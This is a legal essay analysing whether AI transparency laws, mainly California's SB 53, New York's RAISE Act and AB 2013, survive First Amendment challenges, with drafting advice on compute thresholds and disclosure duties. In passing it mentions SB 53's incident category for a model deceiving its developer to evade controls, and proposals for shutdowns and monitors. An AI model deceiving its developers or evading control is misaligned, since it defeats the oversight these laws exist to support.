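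*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) made the *Zauderer* test harder for states to rely on. California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of them opposed to abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial topic. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. This duty failed too, even though it concerned a plain fact about the centre, because the state had not justified the burden. For example, a billboard with a two-word slogan might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. The Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted safety warnings or factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

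Judges apply the intermediate *Central Hudson* test to disclosures that are commercial speech but don't fit *Zauderer*, and strict scrutiny to disclosures that aren't commercial speech. The choice of test therefore depends partly on what counts as commercial, and Sokhansanj and Arnold report that courts disagree about that too.

The Ninth Circuit's rulings on product warnings show how broadly courts can read "controversial." In 2019 it upheld a local rule that made shops warn customers about carrying a phone in a pocket, because the warning didn't force them to take sides in a heated political argument. Courts have since rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and about acrylamide, a chemical found in some cooked foods, because scientists dispute the risk. Experts also disagree about whether AI models could cause a catastrophe, so a law that made developers print a warning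 that they could would be vulnerable to challenge, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires one.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has been more lenient. It applied *Zauderer* to labels on products containing mercury in 2001 and to calorie counts on restaurant menus in 2009, although neither rule was mainly meant to correct deceptive advertising. A Ninth Circuit ruling against SB 53 would not bind the Second Circuit, so a reporting duty blocked in California might survive in New York.

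### Content-moderation reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, applied to social media companies with at least $100 million in annual revenue. It required them to post their terms of service and report twice a year to the attorney general, who would publish the reports. Each company had to say whether its terms defined certain categories of content, including hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and provide any definitions. It also had to describe its policies on those categories and count the posts it had flagged and acted on in each. Penalties could reach $15,000 per violation per day.

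X sued in 2023. The trial judge applied *Zauderer* and denied a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit reversed on September 4, 2024, as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged in a brief. Judge Milan Smith treated the reports on the listed categories as noncommercial speech because they didn't propose a sale or describe the terms of one, and because a company had to explain in them its position on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics" (opinion quoted in Sokhansanj and Arnold).

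California described the law as a transparency measure, but Smith asked, "transparency into what?" He reasoned that a company that tells the public what it counts as racism takes a side in a political argument, even if it describes its policy accurately. He applied strict scrutiny and found the duty too broad, because the state could have asked whether a company moderates a type of content without asking it to define that type.

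The duty failed in every application because the state had chosen the categories and they were the same for every company, regardless of its size or the nature of its users. This reasoning is weakest where a company could truthfully report that its terms didn't define hate speech, since that answer commits it to very little. But the company would still have been required to answer, and the public would still have compared it with its competitors on a scale set by the state.

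X and California settled in February 2025. California accepted a permanent order barring it from enforcing the reporting duties on the listed categories and agreed to pay about $345,000 of X's legal fees. The rest of AB 587 survived, so companies must still post their terms of service and file them with the state. The Ninth Circuit had indicated that a law could require companies to disclose their terms of service and existing moderation policies. This matters for AI developers because their safety frameworks are also existing policies.

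### The Design Code's impact assessments

Three weeks earlier, the Ninth Circuit had ruled on a different kind of report, the assessment required by California's Age-Appropriate Design Code. A business had to write this assessment before offering a new service that children were likely to use. In it, the business had to identify risks to children from its handling of data and answer a set of questions, including whether the design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful, content". The business then had to make a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before children used the service.

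Smith's opinion held that this duty compelled companies to speak and pushed them to restrict other people's speech. A video site would have to say which videos might harm children and plan how to deal with them, which in his view made the company a censor for the state. He applied strict scrutiny and found that the duty probably failed it, because California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, taught parents to use them and relied on existing criminal laws.

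Businesses would have given the assessments only to the attorney general, on request, and the state would have kept them confidential. These limits did not save the requirement from a First Amendment challenge, so legislators may not avoid the same problem by having AI risk assessments sent to an agency instead of the public.

The court thought the problem was the same in every application, because every covered business had to answer the question about harmful content. That reasoning is slightly hard to reconcile with the 2026 ruling on the code's coverage, in which ride-share and payment apps helped to save the act because their content was irrelevant. Lyft could have answered the question in one line, so the two rulings are consistent only if the problem is having to answer it at all.

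Smith distinguished the assessments from a duty to report purely factual information, such as the number of privacy complaints a business receives. Under that distinction, an AI law could safely require developers to report the number of attempted thefts of a model, but not whether the model's answers could harm society.

### Emissions and climate risk

The Ninth Circuit drew the line between facts and judgments more precisely on November 9, 2026, in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*. Business groups had challenged two 2023 California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The court estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675, according to the Dispute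 Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

SB 253 divides emissions into those from a company's own operations (Scope 1), those from the energy it buys (Scope 2), and those from suppliers, customers and others it doesn't control (Scope 3). Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, writing for a divided panel, held that reports on Scopes 1 and 2 are commercial speech because they state facts about the company's operations and bear on investors' decisions. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the opinion compares them to "product warnings in capital markets". These reporting requirements probably survive intermediate scrutiny. The court credited studies finding that similar mandatory reporting had cut emissions by about 7% to 8%.

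The requirement to report Scope 3 emissions probably fails strict scrutiny. The court did not regard the reports as commercial speech, because they mostly describe what other companies do. Applying strict scrutiny, it objected that a company would have to collect figures from its suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and that neither method is accurate enough to justify the burden. The state also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions.

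SB 261 probably fails completely. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the court distinguished reports of past emissions from predictions about future laws, lawsuits and damage to reputation, and from judgments about how a company should change its business in response. The court saw the predictions and judgments as value-laden opinions on a contested political subject, given within a state-prescribed framework.

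The court also said that California could have used less restrictive means, such as encouraging voluntary reports or regulating emissions directly. An emissions limit counts as less restrictive under strict scrutiny because it doesn't restrict speech, though most companies would find it far more restrictive than a duty to report emissions. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a legislature that loses a mild reporting law may replace it with direct controls on models.

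*Sanchez* is a prediction of the final outcome, made at the preliminary injunction stage, and the losing side could ask a larger panel or the Supreme Court to review it. The trial judge must also decide whether the Scope 3 duty is severable. If it isn't, the valid duties in SB 253 could be struck down too, although companies' first reports under those duties were due the day after the ruling.

### Training data and *xAI v. Bonta*

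California's AB 2013 was the first AI transparency law to face a serious test of this kind. Since January 1, 2026, developers of generative AI systems available to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used. It also applies to systems released since 2022. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that the summary must cover:

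- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- how the data serves the system's purpose, what types of data points there are, and how many, at least as a range;
- whether the data includes copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data, and whether it used synthetic (machine-made) data; and
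- when the developer collected the data and first used it.

The law exempts some security, aviation and defence systems but not small companies. It has no penalties of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that an Assembly committee expected the state to enforce it through California's Unfair Competition Law. Local prosecutors and private people who have lost money can also sue under that law, so an injunction against the attorney general alone might not fully protect a developer.

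xAI sued on December 29, 2025. The next day it posted a summary that it said revealed no trade secrets, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports. The state argued that xAI lacked standing. Judge Jesus Bernal disagreed, because the company plainly didn't want to disclose more and the state would not promise to leave it alone. A developer can therefore comply in part and still challenge the law.

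xAI argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels speech, and is too vague. In his order of March 4, 2026, Bernal found none of these constitutional claims likely to succeed on the evidence so far.

The takings claim required xAI to identify its secrets. xAI alleged in its complaint that datasets can give a company an advantage, but not that its own were unusual in size or content, or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. It also conceded that many AI companies use overlapping data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals". Describing a secret precisely in a public complaint would have revealed it, but courts can accept such details under seal.

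On vagueness, Bernal noted that xAI used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. He thought the list of topics told developers enough even though it isn't exhaustive, since a law can be clear without any list. He did not answer xAI's question about whether it had to describe systems it licensed from others, because xAI had brought only an as-applied challenge and had not said it had any such systems.

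The speech claim was the closest. Ninth Circuit precedent on drug-price reports distinguishes reports to a government agency from disclosures to the public, and generally applies strict scrutiny to public disclosures unless they are commercial speech. Bernal thought the summaries required by AB 2013 were probably commercial speech because they help people compare models. xAI said the state really wanted to influence what its models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found that idea only in arguments from a labour group that supported the bill, not in the bill's text. A customer might simply want to know whether a model was trained on medical data before asking it about an illness.

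He then applied *Central Hudson* and wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no customer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he added that xAI might still win if evidence shows that high-level summaries do little to help customers make important decisions, or that the law requires more than it needs to. Consumer curiosity alone would probably not be a substantial enough interest.

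Bernal treated these gaps in the evidence as a weakness in xAI's case, and that is the part of his order most open to attack. Under *Central Hudson*, the state has to justify the law. The Supreme Court held in *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004) that when the government will bear the burden of proof at trial, it also bears it at the preliminary injunction stage. If it is still unclear whether AB 2013 goes further than necessary, xAI can argue that California has not met its burden.

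The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The trial court has paused its case, and AB 2013 remains in force. xAI wants strict scrutiny and says that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. California's brief calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The Knight Institute, a free speech group, urged the court to apply a relaxed test to laws that help accurate information about products reach the public (*xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

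*Sanchez*, decided nine days before the argument, helps California on most of the twelve topics because they concern the developer's own actions. xAI can compare the data-ownership question to Scope 3 emissions reporting, since the answer may depend on third parties' rights. But a developer knows where it got its data far better than a retailer knows its suppliers' emissions. The summaries also require fairly little in practice. OpenAI's summary lists broad groups, such as public material, data from partners and information from users, and gives around 2018 as the start of collection.

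Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear the appeal could undo other disclosure laws. The title exaggerates what the order could do, since an as-applied win would protect only xAI. The danger lies in the reasoning, because if the Ninth Circuit holds that facts about how a developer built its product aren't commercial speech, every public report that SB 53 requires will face strict scrutiny.

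### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power and places its heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The act mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain conduct, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

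New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to SB 53. The amended act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, which regulated conduct, and kept the disclosure duties, which are easier to challenge as compelled speech.

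Both acts apply to a small group of companies with nearly identical duties, which makes a facial challenge easier to prepare. A challenger would not have to investigate thousands of unfamiliar services, as NetChoice had to, and could argue that any flaw in a reporting duty affects every developer in the same way.

### The published safety framework

SB 53 requires large developers to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reduces risks, uses outside evaluators, protects its models from theft and manages risks from using them internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. New York's amended act imposes a similar duty.

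A challenger would rely on the Design Code ruling and on SB 261. Like those laws, the act makes a company consider what might go wrong and explain what it will do about it. A developer writing a framework must also make predictions, since nobody has yet seen a model cause a catastrophe of the kind the act describes. The disclosures are also less closely tied to a sale than those under AB 2013. A business that buys access to a model may want to know whether its developer can keep it secure, but a biological attack would do the most harm to people who are not the developer's customers.

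The state has good answers. The act requires a company to describe how it approaches these subjects but doesn't prescribe an answer, so a developer that thinks the danger is exaggerated can say so. The framework covers the company's own products, not its views on other people's speech. Mass death is also a less political subject than racism or climate policy, although arguments about AI risk have become more partisan. The Ninth Circuit indicated in *X Corp.* that a state may require disclosure of existing policies, and several large developers had published safety frameworks before any law required them. Even xAI has published one, dated the day before SB 53 took effect. That doesn't rule out a lawsuit, since xAI posted its training-data summary while suing over AB 2013.

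A facial challenge to the framework duty is therefore plausible in the Ninth Circuit but far from certain to succeed. The outcome probably depends on whether the judges treat the framework as a description of safety practices, like a factory's fire plan, or as an essay on the future of AI. The framework looks more like an essay as the state demands more detailed risk predictions.

If a court struck down only the publication requirement, it could remove a few words and leave the duties to write, implement and comply with a framework. SB 53's severability clause would support this. Developers would reply that writing the framework is itself compelled speech, as in the Design Code case, and that a law with "transparency" in its title makes little sense without publication. If the court struck down the whole framework duty, provisions that mention the framework would have nothing to refer to,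 but the incident-reporting and whistleblower rules would still work.

### Transparency reports

SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company releases a new frontier model. Every covered developer must state basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the role of any outside evaluators.

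A requirement to disclose the basic facts is about as safe from legal challenge as a compelled disclosure can be. These facts resemble Scope 1 emissions and the easier topics in AB 2013, and customers clearly use them. A facial challenge to the requirement would probably fail even if xAI wins its appeal on a narrow ground, such as that a list of data sources reveals trade secrets.

The risk summaries are closer to SB 261, but part of each summary reports past events. A developer might write that it tested whether the model could help a novice make a pathogen, that the model answered 40% of the questions correctly, and that it therefore considers the risk acceptable. A court that follows *Sanchez* could treat the factual report differently from the judgment about risk, and might be able to preserve the factual items because the statute refers separately to assessments, results and evaluators.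 A word such as "results" would be harder to divide because it covers both the score and the conclusion.

The state also needs evidence that the summaries achieve something. California supported its emissions rule with studies of what companies did after similar rules took effect. Comparable studies of AI safety reports will take years, because the duties are new and apply to few companies. Under intermediate scrutiny a judge may accept expert opinion and common sense in the meantime, but strict scrutiny requires stronger evidence.

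If a court struck down the risk-summary requirement, the public would still have the framework and learn what a model is for, but would not learn whether the company had followed the framework for that model. That is a large loss, because a promise to run tests is of little use if nobody can see whether the company ran them.

### Reports to a state agency

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include model theft or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that materializes. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did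 not occur in a test designed to provoke it. California exempts the reports from its public records law. New York gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

These duties are the least legally vulnerable of the reporting rules, and a facial challenge to them would probably fail. They mostly concern past events, and governments have long required similar reports about aircraft accidents, side effects of medicines and stolen personal data. *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the drug-price precedent that Bernal cited, upheld an Oregon law requiring drug manufacturers to report to a state agency.

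The category about deceptive models is the hardest to defend, because a developer has to judge both whether the model was deceiving it and how much the risk has risen. A challenger might argue that the category is vague and that it requires developers to state opinions. But the judgment is technical, and the category clearly applies in some cases. A court could block this category and leave the others in force, because they don't depend on it.

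Another SB 53 duty looks similar but is more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. Large developers must send the emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The Design Code ruling shows that keeping such risk assessments confidential doesn't make the requirement constitutional.

California also has to use the incident reports it collects. The state lost the charity donor case partly because it could not show that collecting donor forms in advance had helped an investigation. SB 53 requires the emergency office to publish anonymized annual reports on incidents starting in 2027. If the office also investigates incidents and warns other developers, the state will have a much better answer to the same objection.

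### Whistleblowers

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for reporting a serious danger from catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to managers who can deal with it. The act also bars contracts that would stop such reports and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's amended act has no equivalent section, but the state's general labour law protects employees who report violations of law or dangers to public safety.

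The closest recent case, *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, at first looks bad for California. On October 29, 2026, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against the state's SB 399, which prohibits employers from punishing workers who skip meetings about the employer's religious or political opinions. Tallman (2026) explained that the ban on retaliation applies only when the employer has expressed an opinion on certain subjects, so it singles out employers for their speech and faces strict scrutiny.

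SB 53's whistleblower rule applies when a company fires or demotes an employee for reporting a danger, regardless of anything the company has said. Employment law has regulated this kind of conduct for decades. A facial challenge arguing that the protection depends on the subject of the employee's report would be weak, because the same is true of nearly every whistleblower law.

The whistleblower rule would also keep most of its value if courts blocked every reporting duty. Employees could no longer report violations of those duties, but they could still report dangers. The authorities would then depend on insiders for information that developers would otherwise have had to provide.

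### False statements

SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. Statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The RAISE Act has a similar ban.

The First Amendment doesn't protect false or misleading commercial speech, so it gives no defence to a company that tells customers it ran safety tests when it didn't. Statements that aren't part of selling anything, such as a chief executive's essay arguing that fears of AI catastrophe are overblown, are harder to judge. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and refused to treat all falsehoods as unprotected. But in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's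 highest court treated Nike's press releases and letters about working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to protect its sales.

A challenger could also argue that the ban is content-based, since it covers lies about one subject. The Supreme Court answered much of that objection in *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), when it said that a state may single out one industry's misleading price advertisements if the risk of fraud is greater in that industry. Because the ban has many valid applications, an overbreadth challenge would probably fail, as Helaman Hansen's did. A developer penalized for an honest opinion would have a much better as-applied case, though the good-faith exemption might make it unnecessary.

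If companies don't have to have a framework, the ban on misleading statements about it would have little effect, although it might still cover a company that adopts one voluntarily. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk doesn't depend on the framework requirement. With that ban and the whistleblower rule in force, California could still punish a developer that lies about its safety work, but it could not require developers to disclose that work.

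### Federal preemption

A federal law could displace these duties without any First Amendment ruling. President Trump's December 2025 executive order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state AI laws, including any that violate the First Amendment by compelling disclosures. An executive order can't give an agency new powers, and it is doubtful that the commission's authority over communications extends to how developers report on their models. The Justice Department's intervention in Colorado did not concern SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

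Congress has clearer power to act. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe a bipartisan House bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, that would direct the Federal Trade Commission to set disclosure rules for training data. A federal disclosure duty would have to pass the same First Amendment tests as AB 2013, because the amendment limits both Congress and the states. Companies that prefer one national standard to fifty state standards might have less reason to challenge it.

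California's SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports in place of compliance with California's own.

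## Drafting coverage, duties and definitions to withstand a facial challenge

Courts have blocked parts of several technology laws because of wording that the legislature could have changed without giving up its aim. In *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that supported California's Design Code in court, says this happened to the code and argues that legislators could delete the vague phrases and keep the limits on data use and manipulative design. Vermont, Nebraska and South Carolina have already passed similar codes without those phrases.

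Drafters of AI laws have the same kind of choice, but safer wording usually has a drawback, because a clause that a court will uphold may not cover the systems that worried the legislature.

### Covering companies by size and audience

A coverage definition is safest when officials can apply it without looking at what anyone says. In March 2026, the Ninth Circuit contrasted the Design Code's definition with others, including one that treated users' posts differently from material the platform supplied itself. A trial judge had found that definition content-based. Only one judge in the cited cases had considered a definition based on users' ages, and that judge rejected the claim that it was content-based.

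Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, advises lawmakers to define covered businesses by their audience or design features. She filed a brief for Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in support of the code, so she reads the ruling hopefully. But this advice follows closely from the ruling.

Suppose a bill on companion chatbots begins like this:

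> This act applies to chatbots that discuss users' feelings, relationships or health, except chatbots that news or religious organizations operate.

An official would have to read conversations to know whether the act applies, and the exception favours two kinds of speaker. A safer clause would use a design feature and a number:

> This act applies to any chatbot that remembers a user's earlier conversations and has more than 500,000 monthly users in this state.

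The second version also covers a bank's help desk and a language tutor, both of which may be harmless. Their owners will ask for exemptions, and so will news and religious organizations. Sponsors often grant these requests to get a bill passed. If they must exempt someone, exempting small companies is safer than exempting a favoured subject or profession.

Size thresholds also carry some risk. Minnesota once taxed the ink and paper that newspapers used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a few large papers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983) because it singled out the press and then a small group within the press. A large AI developer could compare itself to those papers. The state would cite *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), which allows a law to treat a medium differently if some special characteristic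 of that medium justifies it. Legislators should therefore explain why size matters, for example because only very large training runs have produced models with dangerous skills.

### Computing power

Frontier AI laws mostly define coverage by computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. That threshold doesn't depend on the content of a model's output, so a challenger would struggle to argue that the definition is content-based. A developer can also work out before training whether the act will apply.

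The training-compute threshold may still be set at the wrong level. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations in the first stage and 4 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, the total is 1.2 × 10^26 and SB 53 covers the model, though a law that counted only the first stage would not. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports Anthropic's clarification that its figures include the later training, so most of the year's Claude models are probably below the threshold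 even on California's broad count. The total could be higher if a company builds each version on the last, because SB 53 seems to add the earlier version's operations to the new one's.

SB 53 doesn't mention the computing operations used to make synthetic training data. If a company used a very large model to generate training data for a smaller one, it would be unclear whether those operations counted toward the smaller model's total.

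Most of SB 53's duties apply to particular models, not to everything a company develops. A company that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer", but it doesn't have to publish transparency reports for its models below that threshold or report incidents involving them. The act only encourages it to report those incidents. The whistleblower section is broader and protects safety staff at a frontier developer who warn of catastrophic risk from any of its general-purpose models, whatever the operation count.

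Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a lower training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs for large developers. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently.

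A lower compute threshold would cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, by the end of 2028. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a 10^25 threshold would burden smaller developers and help richer ones (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). A revenue condition would address much of that objection. SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a legislature could apply the lower threshold only to them. But this would exempt a start-up that had raised billions of dollars from investors and had hardly any sales.

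A fixed computing threshold can also become too low or too high over time. As computing gets cheaper, more ordinary models exceed the threshold, so Epoch AI, a research group, expects regulators either to cope with a large number of models or to raise it. But better training methods also allow dangerous models to stay below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to SB 53's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the act covers them and whether outsiders can check. Computing power is hard for outsiders to check because developers usually keep the figures secret, and outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's. The legislature would have to pass a new law each time to adopt the department's recommendations.

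*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that regulators should use computing power to find models that deserve a closer look, and use evaluations to decide what to require of them. A drafter could follow that advice by replacing this definition:

> "Covered model" means a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

with one that has two steps:

> "Covered model" means a model that (1) was trained by a developer with annual revenue above $500 million using more than 10^25 operations, including operations for later training and for producing training data, and (2) scores above the level the Department has set on a published test of hacking or biological weapons skills.

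The two-step definition is better targeted but harder to apply. A developer can't know before training whether the model will score above the level. The score also depends on how much effort the tester makes. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that letting AI agents use more computing power during a test changes how capable they appear. A developer could stay below the level by running a test with little computing power, so the department would also have to specify how much the test must use.

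The second condition also brings back some First Amendment risk, because a tester has to read the model's answers. The state can reply that the test measures a dangerous skill and that the law doesn't forbid any answer. That is a good reply, but the state wouldn't need it if the law used only a count of operations. Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, would be more neutral than a skills test, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

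### Separating conduct from publication

A law that regulates conduct may avoid First Amendment review altogether. In *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), New York officials wanted to close an adult bookstore because customers used it for prostitution. The Supreme Court held that the owners had no First Amendment defence because the closure law had nothing to do with books. By the same reasoning, a duty to protect a model from theft should not count as a speech rule just because the model produces text. *Arcara* makes an exception for laws that single out people engaged in expression, and developers would argue that an AI security law does this. That argument is weaker if the state can point to similar security duties for banks or power companies.

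SB 53 doesn't take full advantage of this distinction. A single sentence requires large developers to write, follow and publish their safety frameworks, and the act doesn't directly require any particular test. The state can penalize a company for not following its own framework, but if a court blocked the framework duty, the state could no longer enforce the safety practices in it.

A bill with the same weakness might say:

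> A developer shall publish a plan that describes how it tests its models, protects them from theft and responds to incidents.

A drafter could split it into duties that don't refer to each other:

> Section 1. Before releasing a covered model, a developer shall test whether the model can help a person make a biological weapon.
>
> Section 2. A developer shall store the model on systems that meet the security standard in Schedule A.
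>
> Section 3. A developer shall publish the name and date of each safety test it has run on a released model.

If a court blocks section 3, the testing and security duties still make sense. But legislators have to choose the tests and standards themselves, and those will become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have enacted, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This adaptability is an advantage of SB 53's approach. Legislators could compromise by putting the conduct duty in the statute and letting an agency update the schedule.

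Recent proposals rely more on conduct. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), calls for laws on testing, auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, and limits on the speed of development. In November 2026 California unveiled proposals for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). These would intrude on companies much more than a reporting duty does, yet the First Amendment objection to an outside monitor is weaker than the objection to requiring companies to write an essay on risk. The monitor could raise a separate constitutional question about searches.

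A court can treat a rule as a speech restriction even if the statute calls it a regulation of conduct. It would do so, for example, if section 1 also forbade the release of any model whose output criticizes vaccines. A testing duty is safest when it covers a capability that could cause physical harm, not the viewpoints expressed in the model's output.

### Asking for facts and choosing who reads them

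When a law requires a company to speak, Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect the disclosure to the product, and to avoid making companies adopt the government's framing of a disputed issue. They also observe that judges in recent cases seem more suspicious of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of ones that tell users how it works, but they offer this as a possible explanation rather than a rule.

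On that advice, a drafter would avoid a clause like this:

> A developer shall explain how its model could endanger society and why the remaining risk is acceptable.

and would ask instead for a record of what happened:

> For each safety test, a developer shall state the test's name, its date, who ran it, how much computing power the model could use, and the score.

The second clause produces less useful information than it seems to. Most readers can't tell whether a score of 40% on a biology test is alarming unless someone explains it, and the company that made the model is often best able to do that. The company can also choose easy tests. The First Amendment doesn't stop a government from publishing its own opinion, so the state could publish its own interpretation of the scores, but it would have to hire experts to do so.

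Drafters also have to decide who receives the report. Ninth Circuit precedent is more favourable to reports that go to an agency than to public ones, and confidentiality reduces the danger to trade secrets. But if only an agency sees the report, the state can hardly argue that the report helps customers compare products. Judge Bernal accepted that argument in treating California's training data summaries as commercial speech. A confidential report therefore needs a different justification, such as helping officials to warn other developers about an attack.

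One solution is to post the test's name, date and score, and send the detailed method to the agency. Another, used in SB 53, is to let developers redact trade secrets and security details from public documents. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This protects secrets without making the whole document confidential. However, it relies on the company's own view of what is secret, and readers can't check that view because they can't see the redacted text.

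### Defining the harm

The Ninth Circuit found the Design Code's ban on "materially detrimental" uses of children's data too vague because a business couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted. An AI bill could easily repeat the mistake:

> A developer shall not offer a chatbot that it has reason to know is harmful to a child's well-being.

A drafter worried about lost sleep could name the conduct that causes it:

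> A developer shall not let a chatbot start a conversation between midnight and 6 a.m. with a user whose account records show an age under 18.

Here the knowledge requirement concerns the user's age as recorded in the company's files, so the company doesn't have to predict anyone's state of mind. The rule applies whatever the topic of conversation. But it covers only one harm, and a company could avoid it by not recording ages. The legislature would need a separate clause for each harm it wants to address, and would miss some.

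If the listed harm consists of words, precision can make a law much more obviously content-based. A ban on chatbots that "tell a minor that dieting is healthy" has this problem, although it is clearer than a ban on harming well-being. Where possible, a drafter should instead name a feature, a time, a payment or a physical injury.

SB 53 sets the thresholds for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere and doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic's draft federal bill uses the same thresholds to determine which models the government could block.

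These numbers specify how large a harm must be but not how likely. SB 53 refers to a "foreseeable and material risk", and people could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths is material. The wording matters less when a law requires a company to describe its own methods than when it lets officials block a model. A legislature that wants to let officials block models should add an objective trigger, such as a test result, or accept a stronger vagueness challenge.

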